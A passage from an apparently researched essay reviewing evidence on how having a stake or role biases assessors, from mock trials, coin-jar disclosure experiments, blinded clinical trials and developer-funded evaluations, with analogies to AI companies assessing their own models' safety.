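The bias also appears quickly. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned 391 law students to argue one side of a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading or to judge it. Afterwards, the students predicted how the real court would rule, most of them less than an hour after receiving their role. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of the judges. Some students saw a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", but it had no detectable effect on the gap between the two sides, which was 26 points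 with the reminder and 31 without.

Spamann notes that a gap of 30 points is consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased. He also doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for the effect. The students no longer had anything to gain when they made their predictions, so they may have favoured their own side just because they had spent ten minutes arguing for it. If so, paying assessors to be accurate won't help much, and what they have been reading and arguing matters more. An engineer who has spent a month writing the case for releasing a model could be biased in the same way.

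### Tests that can only confirm

McAuliff and Arter partly explain their result by positive testing, the habit of looking for evidence that would fit what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated it with tasks in which people had to discover a hidden rule. The child-witness experts seem to have formed a theory from knowing which side had approached them, although nobody gave them one to test.

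Programmers can fall into the same habit when they test their own code. Suppose a programmer writes a function that should accept real dates and reject everything else. She tries 3 March, 14 July and 25 December, and it accepts all three. The function also accepts 31 June, which she could never discover by trying real dates. One impossible date might have exposed the fault, but she is thinking about what the function is for, so real dates come to mind first. This mistake doesn't require a stake in the program, and an independent tester who works from the same description may well try the same dates. He has an advantage only if he sets out to make the program fail, as a red-teamer does.

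Babcock and colleagues tested a similar remedy. They gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students, whose course grades depended partly on how well they bargained. Before bargaining, students in half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between the two parties' predictions was about $21,800 in the ordinary pairs and $4,700 in the pairs that made lists. Nine of the 26 ordinary pairs failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 others. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

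This is the most encouraging result in this group of studies, and the method costs almost nothing. But neither the opponent nor the judge saw the lists, so the students lost nothing by being frank. An AI tester who writes down the worst faults in her company's model may have to show the list to a manager, and lawyers could later obtain it.

### Declaring the conflict

People with a stake can at least declare it, so that others can allow for it. Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016) point out in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?* that rules on auditors' independence assume disclosure reduces bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make bias worse, based mainly on an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in jars.

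Students acting as advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Other students, the estimators, read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made a guess. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version, a note in large bold type told the estimator about this conflict. All the advisers also wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages for six jars, which were really worth $18.16 on average:

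| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated their private estimates by about $3.30, while those whose conflict was disclosed exaggerated by about $7.10. Estimators who saw the note disclosing the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice was $4 higher. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

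The advisers' private estimates hardly moved, so most of this exaggeration was probably deliberate. By contrast, the private valuations of the agents in the company sale moved a long way. The coin advisers had money at stake but no client, which fits the suggestion that money changes what people say more than what they believe. The value of a jar of coins may also be less open to argument than the value of a company.

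A weakness of the jar experiment is that people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain therefore reports a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated house prices, and each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they were rewarded for accuracy, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed conflict of interest and $255,000 when they had disclosed it.

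Other experiments have given different results. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009), investors could refuse to invest, and some could also pay to have a bad adviser fined. Disclosure alone did not make the advice more biased, but it did not reduce the bias enough to solve the problem. Disclosure with the threat of a fine reduced it markedly. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can raise or lower bias, depending on whether advisers think people in their position are supposed to put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments with good results for disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

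That objection matters for safety reports. Everyone knows that an AI company has a stake in its own model, so the conflict is already disclosed, but this doesn't tell readers how far to discount the results. They may also fail to discount them even if they know the direction of the bias. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated the population of the United States, which was then 281 million, after seeing a suggestion of either 422 million or 141 million. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up or down. The students' answers moved towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

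### From an afternoon's role to a builder's stake

These experiments show that taking a side can change an honest judgement, but most of them compare one partisan with another. For safety assessments, the relevant comparison is between a partisan and a neutral person, and that difference is probably smaller. In Spamann's mock trials, the judges' predictions differed from one side's by 10 points and from the other's by 20. The auditor experiment compares a company's own auditor with someone working for an outsider, and its difference of 8 points is among the smaller ones.

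A builder's stake is also much larger than $3 and lasts for years, but there is little evidence that this makes the bias larger. Pay had no clear effect on private valuations in the company sale. In Spamann's study, the gap was 29 points among students who received their role five days in advance, about the same as among those who received it in class, although he did not assign the timing at random. None of the participants had built the thing they were judging, so the experiments can't show how having built it would affect their judgement.

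Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their participants faced no threat of punishment for fraud, whereas professionals can lose a licence or go to prison. Researchers can't put anyone's livelihood at risk in a laboratory, though they have changed who pays real inspectors, as with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The experiments also remove the builder's main advantage, which is knowing far more about the system than any outsider. Both sides usually read the same file, which makes the comparison fair. These studies measure an assessor's bias but provide little evidence about how widely her estimates scatter, which also affects her accuracy. An engineer could be as partisan as the agents in the company sale and still judge her own system's risk more accurately than a neutral stranger.

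## Clinical trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same patients

In some clinical trials, two assessors judge each patient, one blinded and one who knows which treatment the patient received. The unblinded assessor is often a doctor or nurse on the trial's staff, and may have spent months hoping the new treatment would work. These trials therefore come closer to a builder's position than the laboratory experiments do.

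Suppose the surgeon who developed the new knee repair examines all her patients after a year. A colleague then examines the same patients on the same scale, with a sleeve over each knee to hide the scars. Because they examine the same people, differences in the patients' health can't explain a difference between their scores. It doesn't matter much if one assessor is stricter, since a strict assessor marks down both the patients who had the new repair and those who didn't, leaving the difference between the two groups roughly the same. If the new repair looks better in her scores than in his, the most likely explanations are chance and her knowledge of who had it.

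### How six patients can change a result

Many trials record a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound has healed. The odds of failure in a group are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment succeeded. The odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the comparison group, so a figure below 1 favours the new treatment. To compare two assessors, researchers divide the unblinded assessor's odds ratio by the blinded assessor's. If this ratio of odds ratios is below 1, the unblinded assessor made the treatment look better than the blinded one did.

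Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group. The blinded assessor counts 40 failures in the treated group and 50 in the comparison group. The unblinded assessor agrees about everyone except six borderline patients in the treated group, whom she counts as successes.

| | Treated group: failures / successes | Comparison group: failures / successes | Odds ratio | Ratio to blinded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
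| Blinded assessor | 40 / 60 | 50 / 50 | 0.67 | |
| Unblinded assessor, lenient to six treated patients | 34 / 66 | 50 / 50 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Unblinded assessor, lenient to six patients in each group | 34 / 66 | 44 / 56 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The two assessors disagree about only 3% of the patients, but the unblinded result passes the usual test of significance (p is about 0.02), while chance could easily explain the blinded one (p is about 0.16). If the unblinded assessor is just as generous to six patients in the comparison group, the ratio is 0.98, so leniency does little harm unless it favours one group.

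### What unblinded assessors recorded

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviews 21 trials, with 4,391 patients in total, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most of the trials tested surgery or another procedure, and assessing most of the outcomes required judgement. In several wound trials, for example, nurses inspected the wounds in person while other assessors judged photographs of them.

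The average ratio of odds ratios was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) from 0.43 to 0.96. Unblinded assessors therefore exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. The exaggeration is 22% when comparing the proportions of patients who failed instead of the odds. The ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across individual trials, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors did not make the treatment look better.

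Two trials that compared a laser treatment for angina with drugs alone had an average ratio of 0.31. In both, a cardiologist who knew each patient's treatment interviewed the patient and graded the chest pain. For the blinded grade, an assistant did the interview and a cardiologist graded the pain from the assistant's interview. Angina grades depend heavily on what patients say and how the doctor interprets it, so hope could easily have influenced them.

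In a typical trial, very few patients accounted for the bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated that changing the verdicts on a median of 2.5 patients per trial, or 3% of those assessed, would have made the two odds ratios equal. The assessors disagreed about many more patients than that (they agreed in a median of 78% of assessments), but most of the disagreements cancelled out.

The rate of agreement between two sets of assessors doesn't establish whether there was bias. In a stroke trial in nine countries, local and central assessors gave different disability scores in 25.8% of cases, according to *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*, but both sets of scores led to the conclusion that none of the three treatments clearly helped.

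Unblinded assessors were too optimistic about both groups, but especially about treated patients. They recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the treated groups (421 versus 649) and 18% fewer in the comparison groups (563 versus 686). Some of the general optimism may have come from seeing patients in person instead of in photographs. That would not explain the extra optimism about treated patients well, since both groups were examined the same way.

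The same research group then studied rating scales, such as scores for the severity of an illness. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, blinded assessors found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations, and unblinded assessors found an effect 0.23 larger. Unblinded assessors therefore exaggerated the effect by 68%, with a confidence interval from 14% to 230%. The percentage is uncertain partly because the true effects were small. The same 0.23 would exaggerate an effect of 0.8 by only 29%.

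The group's third review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014), covers trials that measure the time until an event, such as a bone healing or a disease getting worse. These trials report a hazard ratio, which compares how fast the event occurs in the two groups of patients. In seven trials that compared a new treatment with a standard alternative, unblinded assessors exaggerated the hazard ratio by 27% (7% to 43%).

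Four other trials in that review compared giving a drug for an eye infection by mouth, which was new, with giving the same drug through a vein, which was standard. The unblinded assessors appear to have favoured the standard treatment, by a ratio of 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82). They may have expected the drug to work better through a drip than as a pill. If so, that expectation influenced their judgments more than any wish for the new treatment to succeed. Across all eleven trials, the two biases partly cancelled out and the combined ratio was 0.88, which could be due to chance.

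### Whether involved assessors were more biased

If a stake in the treatment causes the bias, assessors deeply involved in a trial should be more biased than detached ones. To test this, Hróbjartsson and colleagues had two raters, who couldn't see the trials' results, score each unblinded assessor's involvement from 1 to 5 as a rough measure of how much the assessor wanted the new treatment to succeed. Involvement did not predict the size of the bias in the yes-or-no trials (P = 0.60) or in the rating-scale trials (P = 0.64).

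This is the best evidence in these reviews against the idea that builders judge worse than other people who know the treatment. It counts against the strongest version of that idea, in which involved assessors cause nearly all the bias and detached ones are accurate. But the results varied so much that 21 trials could have detected only a very large difference between the two kinds of assessors. If half the trials had deeply involved assessors and half had detached ones, then by a rough calculation the average ratios would have had to be about 0.43 and 0.95, respectively, for the difference to be statistically significant.

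The same method also failed to confirm the almost universal expectation that vague outcomes produce more bias than clearer ones (P = 0.27). The ratio was 0.55 in the trials with the vaguest outcomes and 0.93 in the others, so there may well be a real difference that the analysis was too weak to establish.

Involvement is also an imperfect measure of a stake in the result. A nurse who changes dressings every week is involved in the trial but may not care which dressing does better. A surgeon who owns the patent might see the patients only once, at the final examination. The trials' funding is a little closer to a financial stake. The ratio was 0.51 in the 14 trials with industry funding and 0.88 in the other seven, but this difference could easily be chance too.

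### Central committees and hospital doctors

In large trials, doctors at each hospital decide whether a patient has had a stroke, for example, and then send scans, notes or video to a central committee of experts. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* explains that researchers usually analyse the committee's verdicts instead of the hospital doctors'.

*Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016), a review from Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical evidence, found no average difference between the two methods. In 47 trials with 275,078 patients, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04). The review covered more than 60 times as many patients as the 2012 review of yes-or-no outcomes, so it looks like strong evidence that observer bias is negligible.

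However, in 35 of those trials, the hospital doctors didn't know who had received the treatment either, so this knowledge couldn't have biased them. The ratio of 1.00 in these trials mostly shows that committees and hospital doctors reach similar results when neither knows who was treated.

In another ten trials, the hospital doctors did know, but the committee reviewed only the events those doctors had reported. If a doctor dismissed a treated patient's mild stroke as a migraine, the committee never saw the case. The ratio in these trials was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27). An outside evaluator who reviews only the incidents an AI company has flagged would be in the same position as these committees.

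That leaves two trials in which the hospital doctors knew the treatment and the committee identified events independently. Their ratio was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12). This is close to what we would expect from the earlier reviews, but two trials are far too few to confirm it. Cochrane concludes that committees might be most useful when hospital doctors know the treatment and could easily misclassify patients.

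Cancer researchers have made the same comparison in trials where everyone at the hospital knew which treatment each patient was getting. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local investigators slightly overestimated the drugs' effect on how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse, but did not overestimate how many patients' tumours responded to treatment. Only about half of the reports that mentioned both local and central assessments gave the results of both, so readers of the rest couldn't tell how much the two differed.

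Central committees also make mistakes. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* points out that a committee may reject a real event because the hospital's paperwork is incomplete, even though the doctor who treated the patient knows what happened. The two sets of verdicts usually gave similar treatment effects, but in a trial called PARAGON-HF, the result was borderline with the committee's verdicts on hospital stays for heart failure and positive with the hospital doctors'. It was also positive when experts reviewed the cases again under less strict rules, so the hospital doctors may have been right.

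### Comparing whole trials instead

The strongest challenge to the Hróbjartsson reviews comes from MetaBLIND, a much larger study that Hróbjartsson also worked on. The study, published as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), compared trials that had blinded assessors with similar trials that did not. It used 397 trials with outcomes that needed judgement, drawn from 46 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of several trials on the same question). The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), so there was no sign of bias on average.

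More subjective outcomes did not clearly produce more bias either. The estimate was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, the opposite of what one would expect, although both intervals were wide. Moustgaard and colleagues write that they were surprised to find no major effect.

When blinded and unblinded assessors work in different trials, those trials may also differ in other ways. Having both judge the same patients avoids this problem. Trials with blinded assessors are usually better run, which should make blinding look more important than it is. But other differences could hide the effect of blinding. For example, trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding, and may also show smaller benefits because more of their patients stop taking the treatment. The smaller real benefit would then offset the exaggeration by unblinded assessors.

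Moustgaard and colleagues also had to work out who knew which treatment patients had received, from trial reports that often didn't say. Putting some trials in the wrong category would pull the ratio towards 1. They had planned to repeat the analysis using only trials whose blinding status was certain, but there were too few. Their method also leaves out any topic on which every trial used blinding, and these may be the topics where researchers think bias is most dangerous.

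The type of outcome explains part of the disagreement between other studies. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) combined four earlier comparisons of whole trials and found a ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) for blinding assessors. Those comparisons mixed outcomes that need judgement with ones that don't, such as deaths, which dilutes any bias. This can't explain MetaBLIND's main result, because that analysis left out outcomes that don't need judgement.

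*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023), a more recent review of 47 studies of different kinds of blinding, found some bias with both methods. For unblinded assessors, comparisons within trials gave a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) across 83 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, and comparisons between trials gave 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). The only estimate that allowed for other differences between trials was 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22). It appears to be MetaBLIND's, since it covers the same number of meta-analyses and trials. Pitre and colleagues have moderate confidence in the comparisons within trials and low confidence in those between trials.

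The intervals of the 2012 review, MetaBLIND and both pooled estimates from 2023 all include an average ratio of about 0.9, so these results are less contradictory than they look. The average exaggeration for yes-or-no outcomes is therefore probably nearer 10% than 36%.

Some trials could be seriously biased even with an average ratio of 0.9. If half of all unblinded assessors were neutral and the other half biased, the biased half would have an average ratio of about 0.81. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their average to correct the result of a particular trial, because assessors' hopes and expectations vary unpredictably between trials.

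### Side effects

Most of this research concerns whether treatments work. Side effects are closer to the subject of a safety assessment, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied them in *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*. They compared trials of the same drug at the same dose and found that blinding the outcome assessors made no difference to the estimated harms (ratio 1.00, 0.94 to 1.07, in 858 trials).

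Trials found less harm from side effects when the doctors and nurses treating the patients knew who had received the drug. The ratio of the odds ratios in these unblinded trials to those in blinded trials was 0.68 (0.53 to 0.87), and the ratio was almost the same when the patients knew. If blinded trials showed that a drug doubled the odds of a side effect, unblinded trials would typically show odds only about 1.4 times as high.

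Xu and colleagues suggest that assessors often become involved too late to make a difference. For example, a patient tells a nurse about diarrhoea, the nurse decides whether to record it, and a safety panel sees the record weeks later. Blinding the panel can't restore a complaint that the nurse left out. Some trials may also have blinded assessors only when they judged the drug's benefits, not its harms.

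The results for treating staff come from only 81 trials, and trials that blind their staff may differ from others in ways that Xu and colleagues couldn't measure. The ratio was also about the same for harms that need judgement and harms that don't, so lenient recording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Staff who know that a patient is taking a new drug may prevent some of the harm by watching her more closely or giving her extra treatment, and patients who know they are taking the drug may stop.

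This matters for other fields because the people who first notice a problem usually work on the system. A safety driver decides whether to record a late brake, and an AI tester decides whether a strange answer was a fault or a fluke. Even an impartial, independent reviewer could underestimate the danger if they read only those notes.

### Knowledge, hope and the builder's role

The gap between blinded and unblinded assessors reflects all the ways that knowing which treatment a patient received can influence a verdict, including through hope for a new treatment, loyalty to the team, money, and an honest belief, based on experience, that the treatment works. These studies show that such influences can change professional judgements of real patients, but they can't show how much of the change comes from having a stake in the result.

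The reviews by Hróbjartsson's group report the unblinded assessors' profession and involvement in the trial, but not whether they had invented the treatment. Some may have, but many were probably ordinary hospital staff. The blinded assessors did not have to be independent either, so some of them may also have had a stake in the result.

Assessors who are close to the patients also tend to know which treatment they received, so it is hard to separate the effects of closeness and knowledge by comparing trials. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined trials from four leading medical journals in which some of the people involved knew the treatment. When the assessor had no other contact with the patients, 71% of the trials reported that the assessor was blind to the treatment. When the assessor was a doctor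 or carer, only 24% did.

Of the 125 trials that needed someone to judge the main outcome, only 26% reported that the assessors were blinded, and about half didn't say either way. Practice may be better in some fields now. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that 44 of 52 trials reported blinded assessors, including all 18 that relied on an assessor's or clinician's ratings.

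A study that isolated the builder's role would need four sets of scores for the same patients. The inventor of a treatment and an equally skilled outsider would each score recordings of all the patients twice, first without knowing who had received the treatment and then, some weeks later, knowing. If knowing raised both people's scores for the treated patients equally, being the inventor would have no additional effect. If it raised the inventor's scores more, the difference would come from her stake in the treatment or her stronger belief in it. Comparing their first scores would show whether they read the recordings differently even without knowing who had been treated.

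Such a study would be practical for any outcome a camera can record. In the nine-country stroke trial, the central assessors scored 98% of the surviving patients from video or audio recordings.

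## Studies run or paid for by developers compared with independent ones

Comparing two assessors of the same patients can reveal bias only in how they judge results. A developer who runs or pays for a whole study can also choose the comparison, the participants and the measure, and decide whether to report the results. Researchers in medicine, education, criminology and psychotherapy have therefore grouped finished studies by who ran or funded them. The developers' studies usually show better results, but researchers disagree about why.

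Criminologists call the two main explanations the cynical view and the high-fidelity view. Sherman and Strang (2009) describe both in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*. On the cynical view, developers bias the analysis in favour of success. Other writers add that developers choose easy comparisons and bury failures. On the high-fidelity view, a programme really does work better when its developer is involved, because the staff are more likely to deliver it correctly. The developer's figure is too high for everyone if the cynical view is right, but too high only for those who use the programme without the developer's help if the high-fidelity view is right.

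### Drug trials and their sponsors

The largest comparison is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It divides the share of sponsored studies that had favourable results by the same share for other studies. This risk ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) for results on whether the treatment worked, so if 60% of other studies had favourable results, about 76% of sponsored ones would. For overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51).

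Sponsored studies were no worse by most standard measures of quality. Cochrane found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, how well they concealed the assignment beforehand, how completely they followed patients up, or how selectively they reported outcomes. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding (risk ratio 1.25, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.50). However, their conclusions agreed with their results less often (0.83, 0.70 to 0.98), although this comes from only six papers.

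Better delivery can't explain much of this, because a tablet contains the same dose whoever hands it out. Another possible innocent explanation is that companies pay for large trials only of drugs that already look promising, while public funders test more drugs with a low chance of success. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, argues that nothing suggests independent funding skews results in a consistent direction, so the bias must come from industry funding. That conclusion doesn't follow if companies and public funders are testing different drugs.

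His account of how sponsors can influence a trial is more convincing. Companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most company-sponsored trials. They can choose the rival treatment, the dose, the patients, the outcome to measure and the length of the trial. A new painkiller could do better than an old one in a well-blinded trial just because patients on the old one received too little of it.

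Sismondo also cites studies of antidepressant trials that companies had submitted to regulators in the United States and Sweden. Trials with positive results were much more likely to appear in journals. Regulators had records of the unpublished trials too, so researchers could observe the selection directly. This is strong evidence for one part of the cynical view, and it doesn't depend on comparing company trials with independent ones.

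Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 trials. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's treatment in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry, and in 85 of 106 (80%) funded by industry together with others. COVID-19 trials favoured sponsors less often and were more common among the jointly funded trials, but by a rough calculation from the published counts, this explains less than 2 percentage points of the 12-point difference.

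These percentages can't show how sponsored trials compare with independent ones, because independent trials have no sponsor to favour. They are probably also higher than for trials in general, since doctors may cite successful new drugs more than failed ones. Siena and colleagues counted a conclusion as favourable even if the treatment worked only in a subgroup of patients. They say their results don't necessarily prove bias, and they think industry influences trials mostly by choosing weak comparisons and interpreting results favourably.

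*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* is a meta-analysis of 49 animal studies of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. The studies without industry money measured larger benefits, yet the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 sponsored studies, compared with 21 of 28 others. The difference in conclusions could be chance (the interval for the ratio runs from 0.99 to 1.60). Sponsored studies may have measured smaller benefits because a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if its animal results are too optimistic.

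### The same teaching programme, tested by different people

Education researchers have addressed the objection that developers may just have better products by comparing studies of the same product. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) used the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's archive of research on teaching programmes. Within the same programme, studies that the developer ran or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies.

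The Hechinger Report, an education news site, described a 2019 draft of this research that covered 96 independent studies and 73 developer studies. Only 18 programmes had both kinds. Studies by outside researchers whom the developer had hired counted as developer studies, so that category covers second-party as well as first-party evaluation.

Even when studies test the same programme, developers may get better results because they deliver it better, for example by sending their own trainers into the schools. But Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to leave disappointing results unpublished. Government agencies and foundations usually expect a report whatever the result, whereas a company can choose not to release one. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that she suspects developers label a failed trial a "pilot" and file it away.

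Unpublished failures could account for the whole gap between developers' results and independent ones. Suppose a reading programme truly raises scores by 0.10 standard deviations, and trial results vary around this figure by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.16. About 27% of trials would then show no gain or a loss. If the developer left those unpublished and reported the rest honestly, the published trials would show an average gain of 0.17, which is 1.7 times the true effect. These numbers are invented, but a gap of this size could arise in this way even if every pupil were assessed correctly.

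Some developers' studies also had problems that better delivery can't excuse. In one, the developer excluded some students from the treatment group after random assignment. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, told a 2019 conference about a study that left out struggling readers who didn't finish the programme, but kept struggling readers in the comparison group. Removing the weakest tenth of students from only one of two classes raises that class's average, even if nobody has learned anything.

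Developers often write their own tests too. Cheung and Slavin (2016) reviewed 645 studies and found effects about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones, according to a summary in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) examined the same question using 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes, according to EdCentral, an education research website. They separated tests made by the programme's developer or the study's researchers from tests made by people without a stake in the programme.

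Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, report that Wolf and Harbatkin found a gap of 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations between researcher-developed and independently developed tests within the same study. Both tests follow the same lessons from the same teachers, so good delivery can't explain the gap. This is the best evidence in education against the high-fidelity view as a complete explanation.

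Tests designed by developers can be valid but narrow. A programme that teaches 40 words should raise scores on a test of those words more than on a general vocabulary test, and the gain on the first test may be real. The result becomes misleading when a school takes it to mean that the programme will improve reading in general. An AI company can make the same mistake if it tests only for dangers it already has safeguards against and then assumes that its system is safe in general.

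Gilbert and Soland tried to explain the gap by examining individual test questions, using 54 effect sizes from 32 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.10 standard deviations on independent tests and 0.14 higher on tests the researchers had made. If researchers choose questions that fit their programme, a few questions might show very large gains and pull up the average. Allowing for how much gains varied between questions reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12, so most of it remains unexplained. In one vocabulary trial, pupils gained more than 3 standard deviations on the word "settle", which the programme hadn't taught directly, compared with about 0.5 overall. Most of the trials used only one kind of test, so other differences between the trials could also affect these figures.

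### Crime prevention and the quality of delivery

Criminologists have found a similar pattern. In 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to stop people from committing crimes, the effects were consistently and substantially larger when the evaluators had a lot of influence over how the programme ran. Eleven of the twelve earlier meta-analyses that looked at evaluators' influence had also found larger effects where it was greater. Both explanations predict this, because an evaluator who helps to run a programme can improve its delivery and also slant the analysis.

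A review of more than 500 studies of prevention programmes concluded that well-delivered programmes had effects two to three times as large as poorly delivered ones. If developers' sites were mostly well run and independent ones mostly badly run, the difference in delivery could produce a gap as large as the one in education without any bias.

The criminologist Manuel Eisner, whose 2009 article Sherman and Strang were answering, compared developers' trials of four prevention programmes with independent ones. For all four, the developers reported success and the independent evaluators did not. Two of the programmes show why it is hard to settle the argument with a general rule.

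The first, Reconnecting Youth, grouped together teenagers at high risk of drug abuse. Independent evaluators found that it increased harmful behaviour, and that the harm grew as staff followed the programme more faithfully, the opposite of what the high-fidelity view predicts. The developers' original study wasn't randomised, and people refused to join the programme much more often than they refused to join the comparison group, which distorted the result.

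The second, Project ALERT, was a drug-prevention course for schools. In the developers' trials, in which teachers gave the lessons, it reduced the number of children who started smoking cigarettes or marijuana. Independent evaluators found no effect when outside adults, some of them working with teenagers, gave the lessons. They later found effects on cigarette and marijuana use in groups whose adult leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. This supports the high-fidelity view, although researchers who look for successful subgroups after a disappointing overall result will sometimes find one by chance.

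Welsh, Braga and Hollis-Peel (2012), in *Can Disciplined Passion Overcome the Cynical View?*, tested for the pattern in 42 studies of police work, such as extra patrols in high-crime places. Effects were no larger in studies where the evaluator was more involved, for example by helping to design the strategy or overcome problems in carrying it out. They conclude that these studies do not support the cynical view and that an evaluator's involvement may be necessary to run a police experiment successfully. But the high-fidelity view also predicts larger effects when evaluators are more involved, so the result counts against both explanations. With only 42 studies, they could also have missed a moderate difference.

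### When the independent evaluators are more favourable

Sherman and Strang, both criminologists, object that researchers look for bias in only one direction. They compare independent evaluators to prosecutors, who may want to discredit a popular programme or may expect a negative result to attract more attention. Their example is the Kansas City experiment of the 1970s, which tested whether more police patrols reduce crime. Robbery differed substantially with the amount of patrolling, but the experiment covered only 15 patrol areas, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The evaluators reported that patrols made no difference, which misled criminologists for almost two decades, until a trial at 110 high-crime locations reached the opposite conclusion. Sherman helped to run that later trial, so he also had a stake in the argument.

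Sherman and Strang also offer their own work as a counterexample. They designed 12 randomised trials of restorative justice conferences, in which offenders meet their victims to discuss the crime. In the four Canberra trials that they analysed themselves, the conferences had no effect on average (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.16). In the eight that independent researchers analysed, seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis, offenders who went to conferences had fewer later convictions (−0.19, from −0.29 to −0.09).

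Delivery was much more stable in Britain and Indianapolis than in Canberra, where the police leadership kept changing. Many of the British conferences were held in addition to prosecution, while those in Canberra replaced it. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show that the independent researchers were more generous, though it does show that developers can publish disappointing results about their own programme. It also fits the high-fidelity view fairly well. In Britain, Sherman and Strang ran the programme and Joanna Shapland's team at Sheffield University evaluated it, so developers can help run a programme without also evaluating it.

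Even that separation wasn't complete, because the British government asked Sherman and Strang to comment on a draft of Shapland's report. The draft measured whether offenders had been convicted again. Sherman suggested counting how many times they had been convicted and combining all seven trials. Shapland added this analysis, which showed 27% fewer reconvictions. The result was statistically significant, although none of the seven trials had been significant on its own. Sherman may well have been right that the first measure missed a real benefit, but he had a stake in the programme, and most readers of an independent evaluation would never learn that someone in his position had proposed the analysis.

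### Therapists who believe in their therapy

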